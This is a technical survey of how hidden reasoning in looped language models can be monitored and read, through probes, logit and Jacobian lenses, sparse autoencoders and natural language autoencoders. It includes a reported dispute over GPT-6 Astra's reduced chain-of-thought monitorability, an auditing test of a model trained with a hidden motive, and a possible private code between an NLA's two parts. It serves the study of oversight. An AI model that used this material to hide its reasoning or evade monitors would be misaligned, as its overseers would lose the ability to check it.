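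Horace He asked Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman", at temperature zero and with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the software always added numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. The fixed order slowed generation, from 26 to 42 seconds for 1,000 requests in a separate test with a smaller model.

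A large change in the hidden states need not change the meaning much. The first split is an example, since Queens, where Feynman was born, is part of New York City. Other splits do matter. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that small rounding differences in early tokens could lead reasoning models to different chains of thought (the steps a model writes before its answer) and change the models' accuracy.

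Written words still seem to limit the growth of small differences. When Jones changed the batch size, far fewer answers changed with ordinary written reasoning than with soft tokens, although the soft-token method was also much less accurate. When two runs of written reasoning do diverge, a person can see the words where it happened.

### How much computation goes unwritten

If words limit how far small differences can grow unseen, the amount of computation between words matters. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) formally defines this amount as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step, such as a written word. Longer reasoning has to pass through the text. The paper's method computes upper bounds on this depth automatically, and its results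 suggest that models that activate only some of their parts for each token probably have less opaque serial depth than models that use every part.

The upper bound on a model's opaque serial depth depends heavily on which steps count as interpretable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that refines a block of text over up to 48 steps. If people cannot interpret the intermediate versions, this bound is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model.

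*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, counts a step as a bottleneck if pre-training prepared it to produce text that people understand, and if later changes have neither widened its possible outputs nor taught the model to treat them as another type of data. Among models with public weights, depth measured this way has grown slowly in recent years and mostly follows the number of layers. The measure does not change with ordinary further training, such as reinforcement learning. It therefore gives an upper limit on how much reasoning can stay unwritten, but it cannot show whether the written reasoning is honest or complete.

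Looping increases this depth. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model architectures, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which sends each token through 22 layers twice, for a depth of 44. The larger Ouro model reaches a depth of 192 in four passes. If each layer enlarged a difference by 2%, the difference would grow about 11-fold over 120 layers and 116-fold over 240, because doubling the depth squares the total gain.

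Some architectures feed more than the written word into the next pass. Raschka describes the Full-bandwidth transformer of August 2026, whose input to each pass combines the token it has just written with the previous final hidden state. Two hidden states that lead to the same word can then still produce different inputs, so writing the word no longer removes the difference between them.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

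The question became public when OpenAI was about to release its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026, *The Information* reported that Astra uses recurrent depth. According to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, the report's source was an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development. "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in vectors that people cannot read. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, said the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

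Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence, and that OpenAI referred further questions to this statement. Raschka thinks looping is very likely but points out that OpenAI has not confirmed it. Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many layers as GPT-4 and no looping.

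In Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander explains the reasoning behind the reply. If a four-layer model runs its two middle layers three times, each token goes through eight layers, and the model can do no more steps between words than an ordinary eight-layer model. On this view, safety depends on the total depth, not on how the developer achieved it. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers, so outsiders cannot convert the factor of two into a number of layers. Alexander uses 120 layers for GPT-4 and 180 for Astra, but only as an illustration.

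Critics answered that the number of loops can increase. Buck Shlegeris, head of Redwood Research, warned that OpenAI could add so many loops that monitoring the chain of thought would stop working, according to Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish news article relaying TechCrunch coverage. The article says Anthropic and Google DeepMind have reportedly discussed the technique too. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Pachocki that "others might" go further even if OpenAI does not, and asked him to lead work on an industry-wide technical standard.

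Adding many loops has practical obstacles. Every extra pass takes computing power that the model could use to write more tokens. Raschka reports that Nanbeige's developers stopped at two passes because more brought little improvement and made training slower and less stable. The small looped models of Liang and colleagues also became unreliable when they ran for more passes than in training, so a developer who wanted many passes would probably have to train the model with that many.

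The size of the incentive is also uncertain. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. A September 2026 study that Raschka describes kept computation per token, model size and cache about equal, and estimated a saving of only 6.8% to 18% in training. These obstacles make a rapid rise in depth less likely for now, but cheaper training could remove them.

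### What OpenAI found about monitoring

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial decrease in Astra's chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well a second model can work out from a model's written reasoning what that model did. Most of the decrease came from shorter chains of thought that left out the evidence or were nearly empty. With longer chains, Astra mostly caught up with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but still did worse in two kinds of test. A monitor that saw only Astra's actions and answers did better than it had with GPT-5.6 Sol.

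Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute which suggest that the tasks it can complete this way may have become about ten times longer, measured by how long they take people. If Pachocki's statement is right, this happened in a model at most twice as deep as GPT-4. Depth limits the number of steps a model can take between words, but it is evidently a loose guide to how much the model can do in those steps.

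Astra also has more control over what it writes. The testers asked models to follow odd instructions in their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text. Astra has improved a lot on tasks it can do without written reasoning, and OpenAI concludes that the risk of evading monitors may be largely limited to those tasks.

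Whether looping caused any of this is disputed. Pachocki said monitoring is becoming harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". According to Soha's *Mô hình AI mới của OpenAI khiến chuyên gia an ninh*, a Vietnamese news report, he argues that stronger models can complete complex tasks with fewer written tokens or none. Raschka also finds this explanation plausible. He notes that the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar performance, and that nobody considers Sol much less interpretable for that reason.

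OpenAI's denial in the system card is narrower than Pachocki's. OpenAI is quite confident that architecture changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. It also reports that this control rose along with the ability to work without written reasoning, and extra depth is one way to increase that ability. OpenAI does not say in the card whether architecture contributed to that ability or to the shorter chains.

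A direct test would train the same model with and without loops and compare the written reasoning. The nearest evidence in Raschka's survey comes from the Full-bandwidth transformer. A version with a billion parameters wrote shorter reasoning on a set of mathematics problems without losing accuracy, but the effect disappeared after the model was trained to follow instructions. The study did not compare it with an ordinary model that had more layers.

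OpenAI has promised to share more about Astra's architecture and its approach to monitoring. It updated the system card on 9, 22 and 29 September, but the change log lists nothing new on loops, layers or the cause of the decrease. OpenAI also says it will not accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit, which it has not specified, unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations.

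## What probes and vocabulary readouts recover from looped models

The more reasoning a model does between written words, the more a monitor has to rely on its hidden states. The monitor may not be able to follow small differences in those states, even if the network handles them reliably. How well it does also depends on its task, because identifying what a state contains now can be easy even when predicting what the network will eventually do with it is impossible.

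### How small a difference a linear probe can detect

The length of a linear probe's weights w limits how much a gap δ between two states can change its score:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖δ‖.

To give an outcome a probability of 90% for one state and 10% for another, a linear probe must assign the two states log-odds that differ by 2 ln 9, or about 4.4. If the states are 1 apart, a weight vector of length 4.4 can be enough. If they are 0.001 apart in an early loop, a probe on those early states needs a weight vector at least 4,400 long, even if later loops enlarge the gap a thousandfold. A gain of 1.24 per pass produces about that much growth in 32 passes.

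Large weights also enlarge all other variation along the same direction by the same factor, so making w longer does not help separate the two outcomes. Suppose the outcomes are equally common, and the states for each are normally distributed along w with standard deviation σ. If the two averages are 0.001 apart along w, the best threshold is right 99.4% of the time when σ is 0.0002, 69% when it is 0.001, and 52% when it is 0.01.

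Training can make the problem worse because researchers often penalise the squared length of w, and this penalty is a million times larger for weights of length 4,400 than for weights of length 4.4. The probe may then rely on a coarser feature that only correlates with the outcome. Rescaling every direction to the same spread before training reduces this bias but does not remove the noise. Rounding can also erase a difference of 0.001 before the probe's training begins, if the network runs in 32-bit numbers and a researcher saves its states in bfloat16.

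The network's own derivatives can supply suitable weights. Let J be the Jacobian of the remaining passes, and let v be weights that separate the outcomes in the final state. Because

v·(Jδ) = (Jᵀv)·δ,

the weights Jᵀv separate the early states just as well, as long as the gap stays small. But one set of weights works for all states only if J is roughly the same for all of them.

This limit may matter little for Huginn, because its measured gain of about 1 per pass would leave most differences near their original size. It matters more for loops that amplify differences, such as Jones's chaotic soft-token loops.

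### Reporting the present and predicting the outcome

A linear probe on one number has only one threshold. In Kolen's logistic map, a threshold at 0.5 gives the current output without error, but the output eight steps later switches between "below" and "above" at 256 different starting values, so the probe predicts it hardly better than a guess.

A classifier can use the states of a trained looped model to predict whether the model's answer will be correct. Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, trained one on states from Huginn. They ran Huginn five times on each training question and gave the classifier the states from the first t passes, with t from 1 to 32. They scored the classifier by ROC-AUC, the chance that it ranks a random correct run above a random incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The score was close to 1.0 on school arithmetic problems and about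 0.8 on Python programming tasks. Predictions improved steadily as the classifier received states from more passes, then levelled off.

This result does not show that the classifier detects small differences. A classifier can score well just by recognising easy questions. The states also cover every token of the answer, so later states depend on words Huginn has already generated. And the classifier is more powerful than a linear probe because it processes a whole sequence of states.

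Comparing right and wrong runs of the same question avoids the first problem. Du and colleagues compared such runs visually, using 100 random starting states per question. When a question produced both right and wrong answers, the correct runs lay close together and the incorrect ones were more scattered. The runs ended in different places, which fits poorly with the claim that Huginn reaches the same final state from any starting state, unless random word sampling caused the difference.

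### Two readouts of the same Huginn state

Lu and colleagues, who found that extra passes hardly improved Huginn's performance in mathematics, also tried to read its intermediate states as words. They gave the model 100 arithmetic questions such as "What is (9 + 8) * 2?", told it to give only the answer, and ran 16 passes. They read the state after each of the four layers in the shared block, using the logit lens and a "coda lens", which runs the state through Huginn's two output layers before applying the unembedding.

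In one example, the logit lens ranked "inc", "unity", "friendships", "igne" and "impulse" highest after the fourth layer, while the coda lens decoded the same state as 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. After the first layer, the coda lens instead gave words such as "answer" and "clarification", and the logit lens gave mostly digits. The rank of the model's final prediction also jumped sharply between layers, and the jumps occurred at the same layer on every pass.

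Fragile states cannot explain why two lenses give different readings of the same hidden state. The lenses must suit different layers. In normal use the coda receives only the fourth layer's output, so there is no reason to expect it to work on the output of the other three. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer's output looks unusual because it must work as input to both the coda and the next pass. Their experiment does not rule out fragile states, however, because they ran each question only once, and testing for fragility would take repeated runs from slightly different starting states.

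Lu and colleagues also looked for a chain of reasoning in 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly. For 2 × 3 + 1, a model that works step by step should favour 6 before 7. In the tests, the intermediate and final answers both rose quickly in the early passes. The final answer was generally ahead, although the two swapped places around the sixth pass in most examples. The researchers see little evidence of a step-by-step chain but say that their tools might have missed one.

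Wang and Reid applied the logit lens to Huginn, Ouro and an ordinary model, Qwen3.6-27B. They counted how often the lens's top token matched the next token the model generated over eight prompts.

| State | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Huginn, throughout the loop | 15–25% |
| Huginn, after the coda | 63% |
| Ouro, in the middle of a loop | 1–7% |
| Ouro, at the end of a loop | 64–71% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, layers 8 to 40 | at most 9% |

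In Ouro, the logit lens works at the end of each loop, where training scored the model's predictions. States in the middle of a loop must contain the relevant information in another form, because they lead to the readable states at its end. Wang and Reid think Huginn is weakly readable throughout because training with varying numbers of passes made its unembedding work with states from many depths.

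The two studies differ on one detail. Lu and colleagues found the logit lens least useful after Huginn's fourth layer, but Wang and Reid found that the probability it gave to the next word peaked there. The studies used different prompts and measures, and may also have recorded the layer's output at different points. A claim that a particular layer is unreadable therefore needs checking with a second implementation.

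### The Jacobian lens in a loop

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2026, averages the Jacobian from an intermediate layer to a later target layer over many texts, and then computes

token scores = W_U · norm(J̄ h),

where J̄ is the average Jacobian, norm is the model's final normalisation and W_U is the unembedding. Apart from the normalisation, the score for a token with output vector u is (J̄ᵀu)·h. The lens is therefore a set of linear probes, one per token, whose weights come from the network's derivatives instead of labelled examples.

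To use the lens on looped models, Wang and Reid treated every application of a layer as a separate layer. They estimated the average Jacobians from 1,000 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens. With the final state as the target, the lens produced little except punctuation in Ouro's first three loops. When they used the state at the end of each loop as a target, it produced meaningful words from the second loop on.

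One prompt was "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". In the first loop the lens gave literal words such as "boots" and "footwear", and in the second it gave "Italy", which does not appear in the prompt. The lens could carry "Italy" from the middle of a loop to that loop's end, but not from the second loop into the third, even though separate readings found the concept in both. Wang and Reid attribute this failure to the loop ends, where Ouro converts its intermediate results into a form close to words and the next loop re-encodes them nonlinearly.

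In Huginn, each lens worked only for the one or two passes before its target. For a riddle about the capital of the country famous for sushi, lenses aimed at passes 4, 8, 12 and 16 all ranked "Tokyo" first shortly before their targets. The answer was therefore readable from the second or third pass onward, but it took several lenses to see this.

The spacing of the targets can also create a false trend. With four targets, the number of readable concepts seemed to rise steadily through Huginn's passes, as if content were accumulating. When Wang and Reid added a target at the end of every pass, the count stayed roughly level through the middle of the loop. The earlier rise came from differences in the distance to the target.

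### What an average Jacobian hides

An average Jacobian can be close to zero even when every individual Jacobian is large. Suppose a small change along one direction raises a token's score by ten times the size of the change in some contexts and lowers it by the same amount in others, at random. The gain has magnitude 10 in each context, but its average over 1,000 independent contexts typically has magnitude about 0.3. Wang and Reid found this kind of cancellation in Ouro. The typical gain of the average Jacobian was 1.24 one layer before the target, but at layers more than a loop away it was 0.13 to 0.3.

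*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* splits the lens's response to a direction v into three factors:

‖J̄v‖ = a · ρ_τ · ρ_c.

Here a is the average gain along v. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. ρ_τ measures how consistent the effect is across later token positions, and ρ_c how consistent it is across contexts. A direction with a large effect can therefore get a low weight if its effect depends on the surrounding text.

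The paper tests this with a binary hidden variable. A visible key sometimes reverses the value shown to the model, so the model has to check the key before using the value. If the key reverses the value half the time, ρ_c is zero for an ideal predictor, and the lens would miss the variable completely even though predictions depend on it. In a small trained transformer, ρ_c was well above zero, so the lens missed less of the variable than in the ideal case. The test used only toy models.

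A second problem is the distribution of the states. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) show that the average Jacobian matches the best linear fit to the later state when the hidden states are normally distributed. But according to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, real transformer states are far from normal, with a few extremely large values. In Yan and colleagues' measurements on Qwen3-8B, the errors from nonlinearity and from non-normal states both grew with distance from the target layer.

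The average Jacobian can differ greatly from the slope of a fitted linear probe. Suppose a network's state h is a single number, always −1 or +1, and its output is tanh(5h). The outputs are almost exactly −1 and +1, so a fitted linear probe would have a slope of about 1. But the curve is nearly flat at both states, so the average Jacobian is only about 0.0009. The same thing can happen on activation plateaus, where derivatives around real states give little information about the jump between them.

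Averaging is therefore a poor way to track sensitive states. When a network enlarges differences along directions that vary from state to state, much of this growth cancels in the average. Choosing what to average can help. Yan and colleagues got better readings of intermediate concepts when they averaged over only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest Jacobians.

### Following a model around a cycle

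Natural text rarely shows what a model's intermediate state should contain. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which every intermediate step is known. The model receives the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order, a starting node, and a number of hops. If the cycle contains 3 → 11 → 6 → 2 → 9, the answer for four hops from 3 is 9, and training never scores the intermediate nodes 11, 6 and 2.

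The main looped model applies a four-layer block eight times. Sesodia and colleagues compared it with an ordinary model of 32 separate layers. At one learning rate, the looped model solved the task in all five training runs and the ordinary model in none. At a lower rate, the ordinary model solved it in four of five runs, so they could compare looped and ordinary models that had both learned the task.

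For every layer and hop, they trained a linear probe on 4,000 prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. To rule out accidental patterns, they subtracted the accuracy of a second probe trained on shuffled labels. They counted a node as readable if the remaining accuracy was at least 50 percentage points. The table shows the first layer at which each node became readable on four-hop questions, for three runs of each model at the lower learning rate. All six runs answered at least 98% of these questions correctly.

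| Model | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, first run | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Looped, second run | 8 | 13 | 20 | 24 |
| Looped, third run | 7 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Ordinary, first run | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Ordinary, second run | 17 | 25 | 29 | 30 |
| Ordinary, third run | 25 | 28 | 32 | 31 |

In the looped models, roughly one more node became readable with each pass. In the ordinary models, almost everything became readable in the last eight layers, and in one run the answer became readable before the third node did. The earlier layers may have computed something useful in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

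The number of hops per pass depended on how many passes the model had. On eight-hop questions, the model with eight passes made about one hop per pass, though it needed two passes for the first hop and later caught up. An eight-layer block with four passes made several hops in a single pass, so it would be wrong to interpret each of its passes as one reasoning step.

The logit lens was much less reliable than the probes. It showed the current node after each pass in one run of the model with eight passes, but only the final answer in the other runs. Sesodia and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why Lu and colleagues, who trained no probes, found so little in Huginn. They also point out that Huginn was trained with varying numbers of passes and on text that has no known correct state at each step.

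Sesodia and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the model uses these states. They replaced the states just before the answer and at its first digit with those from a question about the same cycle but a different starting node. In two of the three runs they plotted, patching after the second pass changed every answer to that of the other question. In the third, this required patching after the sixth pass. An untrained model gave neither question's answer.

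This shows that the copied states determine the answer, but they may contain more than the current node. A harder test copies states between questions with different cycles. If the state holds only the current node, the model should continue from that node along the new cycle. In four of five runs it did so no more often than chance, and in the other run it did so only 19% of the time. The patched state may already contain later parts of the walk, or it may be inconsistent with the states at unpatched positions. The patching therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the probe results suggest.

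Liang and colleagues had more success with a similar test on chains of relations. When they replaced the state at the answer position with one from another question, the model applied the next relation in the original question to the other question's entity, even on chains longer than those in training. The running state may have transferred more easily because their model learned the graph during training, while the cycle in Sesodia and colleagues' task changes with every prompt.

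### Readable information and usable information

A probe can still detect information after the network has stopped using it. In the permutation task, probes detected a node for about two passes after the model had moved past it, while the model's unembedding gave such nodes at most 10% of the probability. Someone relying on the probe alone could mistake a past step for the current one.

Liang and colleagues, who showed that entities can stay readable but no longer support the next step, found a similar effect for relations. In the model that receives its input on every pass, they found a direction that separates relations waiting for use from those already used. On 20-token inputs, they replaced the state of the 14th relation with its own later state, from after the relation had been used. The relation itself stayed the same, so a probe trained only to name it need not detect the change,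 but the model then applied it correctly only 9.4% of the time. Adding the direction restored accuracy to 93.8%, the same as in the unmodified model, while a random direction of equal length had no effect.

Looped models can also answer correctly when their intermediate values are hard to read. One looped model in the permutation study answered 99% of eight-hop questions correctly, although hops 2 to 7 never became readable. Liang and colleagues found that models gave correct answers with weakly readable intermediate values on tasks where the model can merge states that lead to the same answer. When a probe finds nothing, the network may hold the value in a nonlinear form, or it may compute the answer without it.

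Wang and Reid point out that the Jacobian lens also cannot distinguish a concept the model does not represent from one it represents but is not using for the next token, because the lens measures influence on the output. Their estimates of how many words a model can represent at once roughly doubled when they changed the readout method, so the estimates depend partly on the method.

A probe or vocabulary readout can report a looped model's state accurately and still mispredict its final answer, because the answer can depend on what the model receives afterwards. Partway through Huginn's loop, Wang and Reid replaced the prompt vectors the model receives with those from a prompt that differed in one word. The model gave the new prompt's answer in all 30 configurations, even when the change began at pass 12 of 16. The old answer faded from the state within about two passes.

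### Testing a reader

Shuffled labels and untrained networks are useful controls because a flexible probe can find patterns unrelated to what the network learned. In the permutation study, probes on an untrained looped model scored within 0.8 percentage points of chance. The probe's training and test data should also come from different prompts. A classifier that predicts outcomes from hidden states should also be compared with one that receives only the question, to test whether the hidden states add information.

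For a looped model, the test should include passes not used to fit the reader. Wang and Reid found that Huginn lenses aimed at passes 8 and 12 were almost identical (cosine 0.9991) when the distance to the target was the same. When the distances differed by one pass, the cosine fell to 0.43. A lens can therefore transfer between passes, but not if the distance to the target is off by even one pass. Varying the total number of passes is a separate test, because a reader may rely on features that appear only when the loop is about to end.

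Causal checks also need controls. When Wang and Reid removed one concept's direction from Ouro's second loop, all 42 previously correct answers stayed correct because later loops could rebuild what was removed. This result could be mistaken for evidence that the model did not need that content. When they removed ten directions chosen to reconstruct the state, only six answers stayed correct. Removing ten random word directions left 37 correct, even when they were removed from all the later loops together.

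Even a reader that passes all these checks can miss small differences between states that change the answer. If its accuracy is no better than chance between two answers for the 1% of states closest to a boundary, and perfect for the rest, its overall accuracy is still 99.5%. A direct test would use only pairs of close states that lead to different answers. Researchers could find such pairs by moving gradually from one state to another and keeping the points just before and after the answer changes, as in the plateau experiments. Those states are artificial, so pairs from repeated runs of the same question would be better evidence, provided the runs diverge before the model has written different words.

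## What is lost when a state is reconstructed or described in words

Probes and lenses detect particular properties or words in a hidden state. Other methods aim to capture the whole state by translating it into a list of features or a paragraph of text, then rebuilding the state from that translation. A close match suggests that the translation kept most of the information. But nearby states can lead to different outputs, so even a close reconstruction may lack the information that determines the output.

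### How much error a score allows

Researchers usually score reconstructions by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖².

Here h is a hidden state, ĥ is its reconstruction, h̄ is the average state, and E is an average over many states. A reconstruction that always guesses the average state scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

The formula squares distances, so the error can be large even when the score is high. The typical error is √(1 − FVE) times the typical distance of a state from the average.

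| Variance explained | Typical error, as a share of the typical deviation | Smallest even yes-or-no difference that must leave a trace |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 126% |
| 80% | 45% | 89% |
| 90% | 32% | 63% |
| 99% | 10% | 20% |

At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, Lee and Heimersheim measured an average distance of about 82 between two real states. A state's typical distance from the mean is smaller by a factor of about √2, which makes it roughly 58. An autoencoder that explained 90% of the variance at that layer would have a typical reconstruction error of about 18, and one that explained 99% would have an error of about 6.

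A reconstruction can lose a difference smaller than its typical error, but does not always do so. Suppose a state holds a yes-or-no property that is independent of everything else, with both values equally common and a gap of g between them. A reconstruction that ignores the property minimizes its error by placing every state halfway between the two values, which adds g²/4 to the average squared error. If g is measured in typical deviations, the reconstruction must therefore retain some information about the property when g is larger than 2√(1 − FVE), the value in the last column. Below that size, the FVE does not guarantee that the property is kept. If the gap is small enough, a reconstruction that explains 99% of the variance could drop the property, while one that explains 60% could reproduce it perfectly and make all its errors elsewhere.

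Rare properties are easier to lose. A property that is present in a fraction p of states and shifts the state by g adds only p(1 − p)g² to the variance. If it appears in one state in 200 and shifts the state by a full typical deviation, it accounts for about 0.5% of the variance, so a reconstruction could omit it and still explain 99% of the variance. Someone monitoring a model for rare misbehaviour may be looking for such a property.

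The score also depends on how widely the states are spread. With a squared error of 1 and a total variance of 10, the FVE is 90%. If a larger model adds a direction with a variance of 90 that is easy to reproduce, the same error gives 99%. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a personal research log, reports an effect of this kind in middle layers, where the score rose with model size while the reconstructions preserved the models' behaviour less well.

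### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which also appeared in the plateau experiments, rebuild a hidden state as a sum of a few learned directions, called features:

ĥ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ.

Here b is a constant vector, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is its strength, which cannot be negative. A researcher can label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. In the basic version, training minimises

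‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ,

where λ sets the penalty for using features.

The sparsity penalty used to train an autoencoder can erase small differences between states. Suppose a state contains a feature at strength a, and the feature's direction has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others. If f is the autoencoder's estimate of a and λ is the weight of the penalty, this feature contributes (a − f)² + λf to the objective. That is smallest at f = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is below λ/2, so the autoencoder understates strong features and drops weak ones. Later designs correct the understatement, but any design that allows only a few active features has to leave something out. Two states that differ only in a weak feature can therefore produce identical lists of features.

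In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested how much reconstruction errors affect GPT-2 small's predictions. He replaced hidden states with their autoencoder reconstructions, and separately with random points at the same distance from the original. He measured the KL divergence between the new next-token probabilities and the original ones. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points, depending on the layer. For autoencoders trained on attention outputs, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7.

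The gap in the residual stream remained when Gurnee replaced the state at a single token, so errors accumulating across the text were not its only cause. The size of the gap varied a lot between tokens. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a random point, and others did far more.

However, GPT-2 reacts little to uniformly random directions, so Lee and Heimersheim repeated the test with more realistic changes of the same length. They moved each state along the difference between two other states, which were either real or drawn to match the mean and covariance of real ones. Reconstructions again changed the output much more than uniformly random points did, but their effects were generally similar to those of the realistic changes. At layer 6, the ratio between the two was about 1 for autoencoders with different numbers of active features. The comparison varied considerably at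 other layers, and they could not explain why.

Gurnee's measurements are therefore still valid, but they are no longer evidence that autoencoder errors are unusually harmful. The errors do roughly as much damage as other changes that resemble natural variation between states. Treating them as uniform random noise still underestimates their effect by a factor of about two to four.

The errors are also systematic. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a linear map from the original state could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its length. Larger autoencoders mostly did poorly on the same contexts as smaller ones. Adding features may therefore improve the average reconstruction without helping much with the states that were hardest to reconstruct.

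### From a state to a paragraph and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, described hidden states in ordinary English instead of as a list of features. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a single hidden state in place of a token's vector and writes a description of it without seeing the prompt. The reconstructor produces a vector from that description. Training rewards the pair when this vector is close to the original state.

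A plain copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives a hidden state this way, so training starts with examples written by Claude Opus 4.5, which read pieces of text and described what a language model might be attending to at the end of each one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned both parts on these examples, which typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The typical error was still 45% to 63% of the typical deviation.

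The training goal does not require descriptions to be true or even readable. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model helps keep them readable, but many of their details are wrong. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 named a chronicle that the text never mentions. About 64% of this NLA's claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of its claims about named entities and 24% of its claims about finer details. The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning.

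A claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions at several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also usually harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this pattern is too noisy to verify individual claims. Both findings come from claims about the text, which a researcher can check. Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check, so Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends reading descriptions for their themes and confirming them by other methods.

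Even imperfect descriptions can be useful. Anthropic gave an AI auditor a model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden motive. Without access to the training data, the auditor found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA, and in less than 3% with other interpretability tools.

Researchers can also use edited descriptions to change what a model does. Before Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a couplet, the NLA's description of its state mentioned the rhyme "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to refer to a mouse, rebuilt a state from each version, and added the difference between the two to the original state. The model then switched its rhyme about half the time. Replacing the original state with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at a suitable layer.

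Reconstruction error may be one reason for the difference. Subtracting one reconstruction from the other cancels any error they share, and adding the result to the original state preserves that state's other details. Replacing the state with a reconstruction loses those details and introduces all of the reconstruction's error.

### Identifying a state without describing it

Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar method for Qwen3-8B. In one example, the text was about Alice giving apples to Bob, but the decoder described Sarah giving away marbles. It kept the structure, a female character giving someone a number of objects, but changed the names and objects. Elsewhere in the same story, it correctly described taking some objects away from a collection.

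Such a description can still identify the state. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev's descriptions were enough to find the right state among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Choosing one of 1,000 requires only about 10 bits of information, and the details can be false as long as they are consistently false. If the decoder always writes "marbles" for apples, the model that rebuilds the state can learn to read "marbles" as apples. Šekrst and Geld (2026) likewise note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a successful reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to recover the state, but not that the text describes it correctly.

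A description can also omit information that other methods find easily. On expressions such as "4 * 7 = ", Chalnev's decoder mostly wrote numbers such as 5, 10, 12 and 15, whatever the answer was. But for problems of medium difficulty, a linear probe on the same states identified the first digit of the answer every time.

Zhang and Turner tested whether false descriptions can still allow accurate reconstruction. They trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from ordinary example descriptions and the other from descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. After reinforcement learning, the first had an FVE of 0.70 and the second 0.68. Claude judged 0.7% of the second NLA's claims true, compared with 7.6% of the first's, which had fallen from 21% before reinforcement learning.

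The false descriptions often quoted the last token correctly, which may account for much of the score. When Zhang and Turner trained another NLA using only the paragraph about the last token, it reached 0.67. They used a small, older model and relatively little training data. The NLA for Opus 4.6 was much more truthful, even though its FVE was lower, at 0.61.

Training removes text that doesn't help reconstruction. When Zhang and Turner added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every example description, the sentence disappeared within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. But training may keep a false claim that varies with the state, because such a claim can help the reconstructor.

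The verbalizer and reconstructor of an NLA could also develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the exact wording did not carry much hidden information. But paraphrasing would not reveal a code in which "marbles" stands for apples if the paraphrase still mentioned marbles. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also scores descriptions with a reconstructor that did not train with the verbalizer. This is a better check for such substitutions, because a reconstructor that has not learned the code should produce a state about marbles rather than apples.

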